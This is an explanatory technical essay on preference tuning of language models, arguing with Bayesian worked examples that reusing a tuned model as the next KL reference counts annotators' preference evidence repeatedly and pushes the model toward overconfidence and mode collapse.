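# Double counting preference evidence when a fine-tuned model becomes its own prior

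## Preference tuning, reference models and calibration

In preference tuning, developers train a language model that can already write fluent answers to favor the responses people pick when they compare several. For any prompt, the model gives every possible response some probability, and it produces text by sampling from this distribution. Reinforcement learning, the field the tuning methods come from, calls such a distribution a policy. Tuning moves probability from some responses to others.

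Most methods also keep a frozen second model, the reference, and penalize the policy for departing from it. The reference is usually the model as it was before tuning. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on a set of preference pairs, then used the tuned model as the reference while tuning the initial model again on the same pairs. The annotators' choices had already shaped the new reference, and the second run applied them again. A statistician who updated a belief twice on the same survey would be double counting it and would end up more confident than the survey warrants. The question is whether annotators' judgements gain too much weight in the same way when a tuned model becomes its own reference.

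### From choices to a reward

Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. People picked the best of four responses for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models. They ranked between four and nine for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. A model can also make the judgement. In part of their work, Pan and colleagues drew six responses per prompt, scored them with an existing model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

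A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are not 36 independent pieces of evidence, because they all compare the same nine responses to one prompt. According to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the InstructGPT team found that shuffling such pairs into the dataset made the model overfit, so they kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged over them. Shuffling had given some evidence too much weight even within a single training run.

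To get from choices to a training signal, developers assume a model of how annotators choose. The standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response y a number r(y), its reward, and sets

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators have a 50% chance of picking either one. Otherwise, the gap between the rewards is the logarithm of the odds that annotators pick the higher-reward response. A gap of 1.1 means odds of three to one, or about 75%, and doubling the gap to 2.2 raises the odds to nine to one, or about 90%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these odds unchanged, but multiplying every reward by a constant changes them. A procedure that inflates reward gaps therefore overstates how far annotators agree.

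Developers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it with a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. They train it by maximum likelihood, minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Lambert notes that developers most commonly go through the data only once, because the reward model overfits easily.

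### The reference and its penalty

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what annotators want, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint drifts toward responses that score well and read badly. Researchers call this over-optimization. The usual remedy is to maximize

E[r(y)] − beta × KL(policy, reference),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's own responses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, draw responses from the policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and average. The result is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient beta, often called the temperature, sets the price of moving away.

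Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1.1 and B with reward 0, the reference gives each 50%, and beta is 1. A policy that stays at 50% has an average reward of 0.55 and no penalty. A policy that gives A 90% has an average reward of 0.99, but the penalty subtracts 0.37, which leaves 0.62. A policy that gives A 75% totals 0.69, and no policy does better, to rounding. A closed-form expression gives the optimum for other cases. So with an even reference and beta = 1, the best policy favours A over B by three to one, which matches the annotators' odds. With beta at 0.5, the best policy gives A 90%, or nine to one, the same as if every reward gap had doubled.

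A round is one complete pass of this procedure, with one reference and one set of preference data. Developers usually run more than one. According to Lambert, Meta documented five rounds for its Llama 2 model, and leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training of various kinds, though their developers have not published the full details. When developers run several rounds of preference tuning, they can keep the original model as the reference throughout (a fixed reference) or replace it with the latest tuned model at each new round (a moving reference).

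Some current training has no reference model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists several 2026 recipes that drop the penalty when training agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use no reference at all. Lambert links the change to rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones. A program can't verify annotators' preferences in the same way, so double counting through the reference is mainly a question about preference tuning.

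### Direct preference optimization

The procedure so far has two parts, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that fits the policy to the pairs directly. It works by solving for the reward. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal

beta × log[policy(y)/reference(y)]

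plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model makes the constant cancel, because only gaps matter. For a pair with chosen response c and rejected response d, the loss is then

−log sigmoid(beta × log[policy(c)/reference(c)] − beta × log[policy(d)/reference(d)]),

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The assumption about annotators is the same as before, and so is the objective. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward, only an implicit one, which anyone can read off from the policy and the reference.

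Regrouping the terms inside the sigmoid gives beta times the policy's log-odds for c over d, minus beta times the reference's. The loss therefore falls only when the policy shifts towards c relative to the reference. With beta = 1 again and a reference that is even between the two responses, a policy at three to one in favour of c has a loss of −log 0.75, about 0.29. If that policy becomes the reference and the pair stays the same, the shift is zero and the loss returns to log 2, about 0.69, the same as for a policy with no training. The policy then needs odds of nine to one in favour of c to reach 0.29 again.

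The formula includes no information about which data shaped the reference model or where the policy starts. Pan and colleagues started their second run from the initial model. The starting point affects how far training gets in a short run, but the minimum of the loss depends only on the reference model and the preference pairs.

### Why the same evidence counts only once

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change with evidence. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

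Suppose two hypotheses about annotators start out equally probable. The first is that they pick the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and the second is that length makes no difference, so they pick it 50% of the time. If one annotator picks the shorter answer, the odds for the first hypothesis rise from 1 to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, a probability of 62%. When a new annotator chooses, 62% is the right prior for that hypothesis. The odds become 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, or 72%, if she also picks the shorter answer, and 1.6 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.64, or 39%, if she picks the longer one.

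Feeding the first annotator's choice in again would also give 72%, and feeding it in ten times would give 99% from a single decision. The mistake is easy to make because the arithmetic is the same as for new annotators who happen to agree. A second update should use the probability of the second piece of evidence given both the hypothesis and the first piece. If a new annotator decides independently, the first choice doesn't affect that probability. A copy of the first choice is certain to match it under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 1.6.

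*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) treats the reference model in preference tuning as a prior and the exponentiated reward as a likelihood, so the tuned policy is a posterior. On that reading, making the tuned model the next reference is the ordinary Bayesian step of using a posterior as the next prior. This is sound if the next round uses new preference evidence, since reusing the old evidence would count it twice.

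The next round of tuning can reuse the preference pairs, the reward, or both. Suppose a developer hires new annotators with the same tastes as the old ones, collects entirely new pairs, and fits a new reward model that is almost identical to the old one. If the developer then applies it to a moving reference, the policy contains effectively the same reward twice, although no pair was used twice. Another developer might refit the reward model on the old pairs with a better method, then tune the original model again against the original reference. That developer has used the pairs twice, but the final policy contains the reward only once. The procedure of Pan and colleagues reuses both the pairs and the reward.

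### Calibration

Counting evidence twice makes probabilities too extreme. To detect this, we have to compare the probabilities with how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated even though 30% of its answers are wrong.

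The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It answers the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in both bins because its accuracy is lower than its confidence. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, would show both points below the diagonal.

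ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and a model can score zero without giving higher confidence to the answers it is more likely to get right. The model in the example got 67 answers right, so 67% confidence on every question would have given an ECE of zero. Calibration also presupposes a right answer, and a preference between two poems has none. A poor score on factual questions after preference tuning is therefore only indirect evidence of double counting. A single, correctly weighted round of tuning could produce the same score if annotators like assertive answers.

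### Three kinds of confidence

Studies of tuned models use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to an answer, the figure it gives in its response, or the agreement among its sampled answers.

The assigned probability comes from the model's output distribution. A model generates text in small units called tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For a multiple-choice question, an analyst can read the probability of an answer's letter, such as B. Long answers are harder to assign a probability to, because the product shrinks with length and many wordings express the same answer.

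Stated confidence is text that the model produces on request, such as "I am 80% sure". The model also assigns probabilities to the other confidence levels it could have stated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to use these probabilities, which is to have the model write "0." and then read the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. The method counts each digit as the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 75%, and a model split evenly between 7 and 9 gets a confidence of 85%.

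An analyst can measure confidence from the variety of a model's samples by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If eight answers in ten agree, the confidence is 80%. For one-letter answers sampled directly from the model's distribution, this figure converges on the probability the model assigns to the answer. For longer answers the two can differ a good deal, because counting groups all the wordings of the same answer.

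These measures can disagree for the same model. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models on exam questions in African languages and found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were essentially equal. The gap remained on questions where both ways of asking produced the same answer, so different answers do not explain it.

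Studies disagree about which kind of confidence estimate is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probability better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that which estimate does best can depend on the way of measuring, even when the answers are identical. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues for using probabilities because they give direct access to the distribution the model has learned.

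That argument has some force for double counting, whichever measure is best calibrated in general. The KL penalty and the DPO loss both act on the probabilities of whole responses, so the excess weight from double counting should appear first in those probabilities and in samples that become more alike. Stated confidence is a less direct sign because it changes only to the extent that tuning also changes the probability of sentences like "I am 80% sure", which depends on which such sentences the annotators preferred.

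## One round of tuning read as a Bayesian update

The best policy in a round of preference tuning is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert calls the result the reward-tilted reference, and the multiplying and rescaling together make up a tilt. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule with the reference as the prior, which is why Murphy could read the tuned policy as a posterior. But Bayes' rule also determines how much each piece of evidence counts, whereas in preference tuning the developer sets that by choosing beta, so even a single round can give annotators' judgements too much or too little weight.

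### Deriving the optimum

Writing out the KL divergence, putting everything under one average and taking out a factor of −beta gives

objective = −beta × E[log policy(y) − log reference(y) − r(y)/beta].

Since r(y)/beta is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/beta), the last two terms combine:

objective = −beta × E[log policy(y) − log(reference(y) × exp(r(y)/beta))].

The product inside the second logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Call its actual sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the target:

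target(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

Replacing the product with Z × target(y) leaves

objective = beta × log Z − beta × KL(policy, target).

Z depends only on the reference, the reward and beta, so tuning the policy can raise the objective only by reducing the KL divergence between the policy and the target. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the target is the one best policy. Solving the formula for r(y) gives the implicit reward that DPO uses, with beta × log Z as the constant that cancels.

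In the earlier example with rewards of 1.1 and 0 and beta = 1, Z is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0, so no policy can score above log 2.0, or 0.69, which the 75% policy reached.

A real network can't represent every distribution, but Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity still holds, so among the policies a network can represent, the one with the highest objective has the smallest KL divergence to the target.

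### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward prevents this collapse, because the collapsed policy maximizes the objective. They argue that adding the penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, with the reward as the evidence and the target distribution as the posterior.

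A reward can be read as the logarithm of a likelihood. Suppose r(y) is the log of the probability that response y is inoffensive. With the reference model as the prior, Bayes' rule gives the probability of y given that the response is inoffensive as reference(y) × exp(r(y))/Z, which is the tilt at beta = 1. A response that is inoffensive with probability 0.9 triples in probability relative to one that is inoffensive with probability 0.3. In general, the event is that the response is "optimal" in the sense the reward defines. Rewards must be zero or below for exp(r(y)) to be a probability, but subtracting a large enough constant from all of them ensures this without changing the tilt.

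The hypotheses in this inference are the responses the original model might have written. The posterior gives the probability of each one, given that the response it wrote passed the test. This inference is easy to confuse with the one in the earlier example about short and long answers, where the hypotheses were claims about annotators.

Nobody can compute the posterior directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Statisticians often handle such sums with variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Training a network on the KL-penalized objective is one such search. At beta = 1, the objective equals log Z minus the network's remaining divergence from the posterior, so it is a lower bound on log Z, the log-probability that a response from the original model passes the test. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the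 same proof and notes that it was already known in research on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

Korbak and colleagues value this reading partly because it separates the choice of a target from the method used to reach it. A developer could also approximate the target without training, for example by drawing many responses from the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones. If the target gives the evidence too much weight, a better algorithm only reproduces that error more accurately. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective so far offers little guidance on the right weight, which depends on settings such as beta.

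### How much one round counts

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that the reference gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. The reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. At beta = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds for A by 7/3, from 0.25 to 0.58, and A's probability rises to 0.37. At beta = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times, a factor of about 4,800, and A's probability rises to 0.999.

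This is because exp(r/beta) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/beta, so the update counts the evidence 1/beta times. The table gives A's probability after one round for three references, with annotators split 70 to 30 in each case.

| beta | Copies (1/beta) | Reference gives A 0.2 | Reference gives A 0.5 | Reference gives A 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
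| 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.9998 | 0.99995 |

At beta = 0.1 the reference model hardly matters. The update is as large as ten independent judgements would produce if each favored A at odds of seven to three. Ten annotators drawn from this population would all pick A only about 3% of the time.

*Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, also describes the penalty as setting the strength of the update. The update is infinite with no penalty and modest with a strong one. A reader commenting on the post guessed that the penalties in common use are weak enough to make tuning resemble an update on a dataset with 50 copies of each example, which would be beta = 0.02 in the formula. Some recent work on mathematical reasoning uses values of about this size and regards them as high. *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats 0.04 as strong regularization, and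 at that setting a reward gap of 0.85 would leave B with a chance of about one in 400 million. The comparison with annotators' preferences is loose, however, because the rewards in that work come from checking answers to mathematics problems.

1/beta can be taken literally as a count only if reward gaps are the log-odds of annotators' choices. If a reward model predicts gaps half as large as they should be, beta = 0.5 corrects the error and adds no extra weight. A developer can check whether the gaps are the right size by comparing the preference shares that the reward model predicts with annotators' choices on new pairs.

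Training may also stop well short of the target. Gao and colleagues, as cited by Hubinger and colleagues, found that an explicit penalty gained no more true reward than stopping training once the policy had moved a set distance from the original model. If training stops early, the policy incorporates less of the reward than its beta implies. Lambert recounts that early work used a controller to adjust beta during training and keep the KL divergence near a chosen value. This controls how far the policy moves, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

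### Exponents in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians sometimes put an exponent on the likelihood too, which gives a tempered posterior proportional to prior × likelihood^w. Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary rule. They choose w below 1 when they have reason to distrust the likelihood. For instance, if a survey interviews several members of each household, their answers partly repeat one another, and treating them as independent would make the result too certain. If 100 answers contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, w = 0.5 gives them about the right weight.

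Generalized Bayesian inference also allows evidence that is not a likelihood. The posterior is then proportional to prior × exp(−w × loss), where the loss is any measure of how badly a hypothesis does. If the loss is the negative reward and w = 1/beta, this update is the tilt. Preference tuning is therefore a valid generalized Bayesian update at any beta, so the form of the rule alone can't show that a weight is wrong.

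A statistician who uses such a rule has to state w and defend it, for example by showing that intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time do so. Developers usually defend beta by the quality of the resulting model instead. Statisticians also mostly temper to weaken evidence, whereas beta = 0.1 corresponds to w = 10, which strengthens it.

### Preferences, uncertainty and the amount of data

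The spread of a policy over responses does not measure uncertainty about what people prefer. Suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and seven pick A. A statistician who began by treating every possible share as equally likely would now estimate that 67% of annotators prefer A, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Entering the same ten choices ten times would move the estimate to 70% and shrink the standard deviation to less than 5 points. This double counting would make the statistician too confident, but the estimate would still be a split of about 70 to 30. The tilt with ten copies, by contrast, makes the model give A 99.9% of the time.

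More evidence should bring an estimate closer to the 70% share, which reflects real disagreement among people. Even someone who knew that share exactly would have no reason to infer that A is the only acceptable response. A policy that gives A 37% can be a posterior over responses, given that a response passed a test, as in the example of inoffensiveness. The 37% is not the chance that A is better. Annotators' comparisons affect this posterior only through the estimate of how likely each response is to pass.

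The formula also leaves out the size of the dataset. Seven choices of A out of ten and seven million out of ten million both give a maximum-likelihood reward gap of log(7/3), and so the same tilt. If all ten annotators pick A, the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite. Real reward models learn finite gaps because they share parameters across prompts and train only briefly, but nothing in the formula for the policy corrects for a small sample.

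A more cautious reward model could help by making the reward depend on sample size while beta stays the same. If the developer uses the estimate of 67% from ten annotators instead of the raw 70%, the reward model's odds for A become two to one, and at beta = 1 the tuned model gives A 33% instead of 37%. With ten million comparisons, the estimate would be 70% and the tuned model would give A 37%.

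More data lets a learner get closer to the optimum. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* proves that, when epsilon is small enough, the number of samples needed to get within epsilon of the optimum grows in proportion to 1/epsilon. But the optimum itself still depends on the same reward, reference and beta. A developer therefore can't find the right beta by counting comparisons, and needs some independent idea of what the tuned model should look like.

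### Matching the annotators' shares

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference matching for the idea that if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the model should choose A over B 70% of the time. A matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which doesn't depend on the reference model. They recommend matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

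Annotators normally disagree on such prompts. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known datasets. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, 72% agreement would imply a split of about 83 to 17. A model that always gives the response most annotators prefer doesn't reflect the preferences of a sizeable minority.

The KL-penalized objective matches preferences when beta is 1 and the reference is uniform, so a reference that gives A 0.5 yields the correct 70%. The table also shows what happens with other references. If the reference gives A 0.2, matching the preferences requires a beta of about 0.38. If it gives A 0.8, no beta works, since any tilt towards A moves the policy further above 70%. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with people who prefer apples to oranges 70 to 30 and a model whose outputs favor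 apples 90 to 10. One correctly weighted update from a reference at 0.8 gives that result, so the excess comes from the prior rather than from counting evidence twice.

They looked for an objective that does match by adding an unspecified function of the policy's probability to the reward and working out which functions give a matching policy. The function is −log policy(y), apart from terms that don't change the optimum. Its average is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's responses are. The resulting objective is equivalent to the reward with a KL penalty, where beta = 1 and the reference is uniform.

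A uniform reference treats every string of tokens as equally plausible, and nearly all strings are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard objective. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so the model had stopped writing readable text. The larger Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 under the standard objective. Xiao and colleagues then applied the matching term only to responses whose reference probability exceeded a threshold, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

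The modified objective reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's, but most of it remained. The mismatch was measured by drawing two responses to a prompt and taking the KL divergence of the model's relative preference between them from the reward model's preference. At beta = 1, the modified objective lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At beta = 0.1, the best result for Llama-2-7B was 1.33, against 1.53 for the standard method, and average response length rose from 131 to 256 tokens.

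Part of the difficulty comes from comparing whole responses. For most pairs, the reference model's relative preference was close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was often in between. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause this. If every token has a probability of one half, a response 20 tokens longer than another is about a million times less probable. At beta = 1, the longer response would need a reward about 14 higher to make up for that, a far larger gap than ordinary disagreement among annotators would produce. In such cases the prior outweighs the evidence, and lowering beta can be sensible.

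Preference matching and ordinary Bayesian updating therefore set different standards. For the prompt where the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2, Bayesian updating at beta = 1 raises that to 37%, while preference matching requires 70%. One copy of the evidence is too little by the matching standard, and ten copies are too many by either standard.

### Targets that are already collapsed

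GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what the target looks like under common settings. Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the many good outputs it could. For any two responses, Z cancels, and the ratio of their target probabilities is

target(y)/target(y') = [reference(y)/reference(y')] × exp((r(y) − r(y'))/beta).

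Small differences in reward thus become exponential differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of beta = 0.001, where effectively only one solution remains. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000, although annotators would prefer it only 50.25% of the time.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. The exponential factor is then 1, so the two responses keep the ratio they had in the reference, however small beta is. If the reference strongly favors one way of writing a correct answer, equally correct but rarer ways stay rarer by the same ratio. In both situations, even an algorithm that reaches the target exactly produces the collapse.

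*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Its mathematics is compatible with the result of GX-Chen and colleagues. Tilting multiplies each probability by a positive number, so if the reference gives every response some probability, none falls to exactly zero. But a response with a chance of one in 400 million will never appear in practice.

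A very small beta can leave the target spread over several responses. Dymetman studies binary rewards, where a program marks each response right or wrong. As beta approaches zero, the target approaches the reference restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In one example, five responses have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are right. In the limit, those three get 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. This is ordinary conditioning on the answer being right, and repeating it changes nothing. With a graded reward, such as annotators' log-odds, each additional copy of the reward moves the target further towards the highest-reward response.

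Dymetman adds that a network that can't represent the restricted reference may still collapse. In his example, one policy stays close to the restricted reference but gives 7% of its probability to wrong answers, while another puts 88% on a single right answer and is wrong only 2% of the time. Once beta is small enough, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective. Loss of variety after tuning can therefore come from the target or from the network's failure to reach it, so it is weak evidence of how many times the reward was counted.

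GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards. By the ratio above, two responses are equally probable in the target when

r(y) − r(y') = beta × log[reference(y')/reference(y)].

Their method chooses a good response with high reference probability as an anchor, then raises the rewards of other good responses until this equation holds. The goal is to cover everything good enough evenly, so if A and B both qualify, they get the same probability, whereas preference matching would split the probability between them 70 to 30. In tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, output became more varied with no loss of quality.

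*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making each output's probability proportional to its reward rather than to the exponential of its reward. Bradley-Terry rewards can't be used directly in this scheme, because adding a constant to all of them changes their ratios but not the preferences they describe. Using exp(r(y)) as the reward would solve this, and the target would then be the preference-matching policy.

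### Whether the posterior is the right target

All of these standards assume that a tuned model should spread its probability over several responses. Some critics of the Bayesian reading argue that a model should instead give whichever answer looks best given the information it has, because the best action is not random. A developer may want a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one response. These critics consider staying close to the original model a hack. If someone wants ten different drafts, the reward can include variety directly, for example by scoring a draft lower the more it resembles earlier ones. The critics do accept that penalizing distance from the original model has practical uses. The penalty keeps the policy exploring, and it slows the policy's movement so that the reward model can keep up with the responses it has to judge.

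Korbak and colleagues argue that even a perfect reward would not justify a model that gives only the single best response. They say a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and they cite evidence that larger models' uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. They also note that in translation, the most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution do better. The translation argument is weaker against the critics, who want the response with the highest reward, which may not be the most probable one. A stronger reply is that no reward model can be trusted completely. The original model has learned a great deal about human knowledge and values from its training text, and a prior based on that text can limit the damage when the reward is wrong.

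Hubinger and colleagues want a true posterior for a more specific reason. Their post grew out of their paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers using language models as predictors of the world. For that purpose, tuning should condition the original model on an observation and leave its other predictions intact. Whether it does depends on the reward. A reward of 1 when a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to a clear condition. A reward for images that people find beautiful could correspond to a more beautiful world, to the tastes of one rater, or to someone trying to please that rater. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using its logarithm as the reward. The reward would then be a real log-likelihood, and beta = 1 would count it once.

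They also observe that tuned models often show mode collapse, and take this as a sign that training departs from the Bayesian ideal. Work by GX-Chen and colleagues weakens that inference, because the ideal target can itself be collapsed when beta is small.

A developer who wants only the best response can count a correct reward any number of times without harm. If A really is better than B, raising A's probability from 37% to 99.9% is an improvement, and the danger is that the reward model ranks them wrongly. For someone who wants a conditional of the original model, 99.9% is an error even when the reward is exactly right, because reaching it requires conditioning on nine further judgements that nobody made.

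## What happens when the tuned model becomes the next reference

A developer can reach 99.9% without ever choosing a small beta. Ten rounds at beta = 1 produce the same policy as one round at beta = 0.1 if every round uses the same reward and takes the latest tuned model as its reference. Each round changes its reference moderately, but the changes multiply across rounds.

### The effective temperature after K rounds

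Write original(y) for the model before any tuning, and suppose that every round reaches its optimum. The first round gives

policy1(y) = original(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z1.

The second round uses the same formula with policy1 as the reference:

policy2(y) = policy1(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z2 = original(y) × exp(2r(y)/beta) / (Z1 × Z2).

Z1 and Z2 are the same for every response, so they only rescale. Each further round multiplies by exp(r(y)/beta) again, and after K rounds

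policyK(y) = original(y) × exp(K × r(y)/beta) / C,

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. A single round from the original model at temperature beta/K has the same exponent, so the effective temperature of the K rounds is beta/K. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, state this as a theorem. They work with rewards that a program can check, but the proof doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

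If beta changes between rounds, the values of 1/beta add. A round at beta = 0.5 followed by one at beta = 1 counts the reward 2 + 1 = 3 times.

In the running example, 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and the original model gives A a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25. Each round at beta = 1 with a moving reference multiplies the odds of A by 7/3.

| Rounds | Effective temperature, moving reference | A's probability, moving reference | A's probability, fixed reference |
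|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.945 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

If a developer wants the model to match the annotators' 70%, the second round helps because it brings A closer to that share. The third round overshoots it, and the procedure has no built-in stopping point, so any positive reward gap eventually leads to near-certainty. If annotators split 51 to 49, the same shift in log-odds takes about 21 times as many rounds.

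The KL divergence the developer sees during training can hide how far the policy has moved from the original model. At the end of the fifth round, the policy's divergence from its current reference is only 0.02, down from 0.08 in the first round, but its divergence from the original model is 1.32.

### Old pairs, new pairs and the same reward

DPO has no separate reward model, but its optimum follows the same rule. Assume that annotators choose according to Bradley-Terry rewards and that the developer has unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses. For a given pair, the average loss is lowest when the sigmoid in the DPO formula equals the share of annotators who pick c over d. Under the Bradley-Terry model that share is sigmoid(r(c) − r(d)), so at the optimum

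beta × log[policy(c)/reference(c)] − beta × log[policy(d)/reference(d)] = r(c) − r(d).

Only the tilted reference satisfies this for every pair, so a second DPO run that uses the tuned model as its reference adds a second full tilt.

New comparisons from people with the same tastes would produce the same preference shares. With unlimited data, K rounds therefore count the reward K times, whether the developer reuses the old pairs or collects new ones.

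With limited data, reusing pairs does further harm by multiplying the sampling error. If annotators prefer one response 70% of the time on average, ten choices give an estimated reward gap of about 0.85 with a standard error of roughly 0.7. Five rounds on the same ten choices shift the log-odds by 4.2, with a standard error of 3.5. Five rounds with ten new annotators each produce about the same shift, but the standard error is only 1.5 because the errors are independent and partly cancel. Both procedures count the reward five times, but reusing the choices also counts the data five times. Pooling all fifty choices in a single round, as a statistician would, gives a shift of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.3.

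Preference evidence also accumulates across rounds under other losses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. IPO is a relative of DPO that uses preference probabilities instead of their log-odds. A response's reward in IPO is its average chance of beating a response drawn from a sampling distribution. The gap in this reward between A and B is 0.2 whatever the distribution, so a round at beta = 1 multiplies A's odds by only 1.22. With a moving reference, A still reaches 65% after ten rounds and 93% after twenty.

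Chen and colleagues also let the tuned model generate the responses that annotators compare in the next round, as many developers do. They prove that when updates are aggressive and most responses come from the current model, the policy can collapse toward extreme solutions if preferences follow a consistent ranking, or oscillate indefinitely if preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also find milder settings that guarantee convergence, and they find similar behavior when they analyze DPO.

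### Why a fixed reference makes repetition harmless

At the optimum of a round, the quantity

r(y) − beta × log[policy(y)/reference(y)]

is the same for every response, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing. In the example, A has gained 0.85 in log-odds over B, and at beta = 1 the penalty for that shift exactly offsets the reward gap. If a further training step pushes A above 37%, the penalty outweighs the reward and the next steps push A back.

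Further rounds with the same reward, beta and reference have the same optimum, so they only bring the policy closer to it. When each round instead uses the latest tuned model as its reference, the penalty for moving away from the reference starts again at zero, and the full reward gap shifts the policy again.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes a test close to the fixed-reference case. Its DPO runs restarted every cycle from the initial model and used that model as the reference. The paper reports that the two traits tested this way, one of them misanthropy, did not grow from cycle to cycle.

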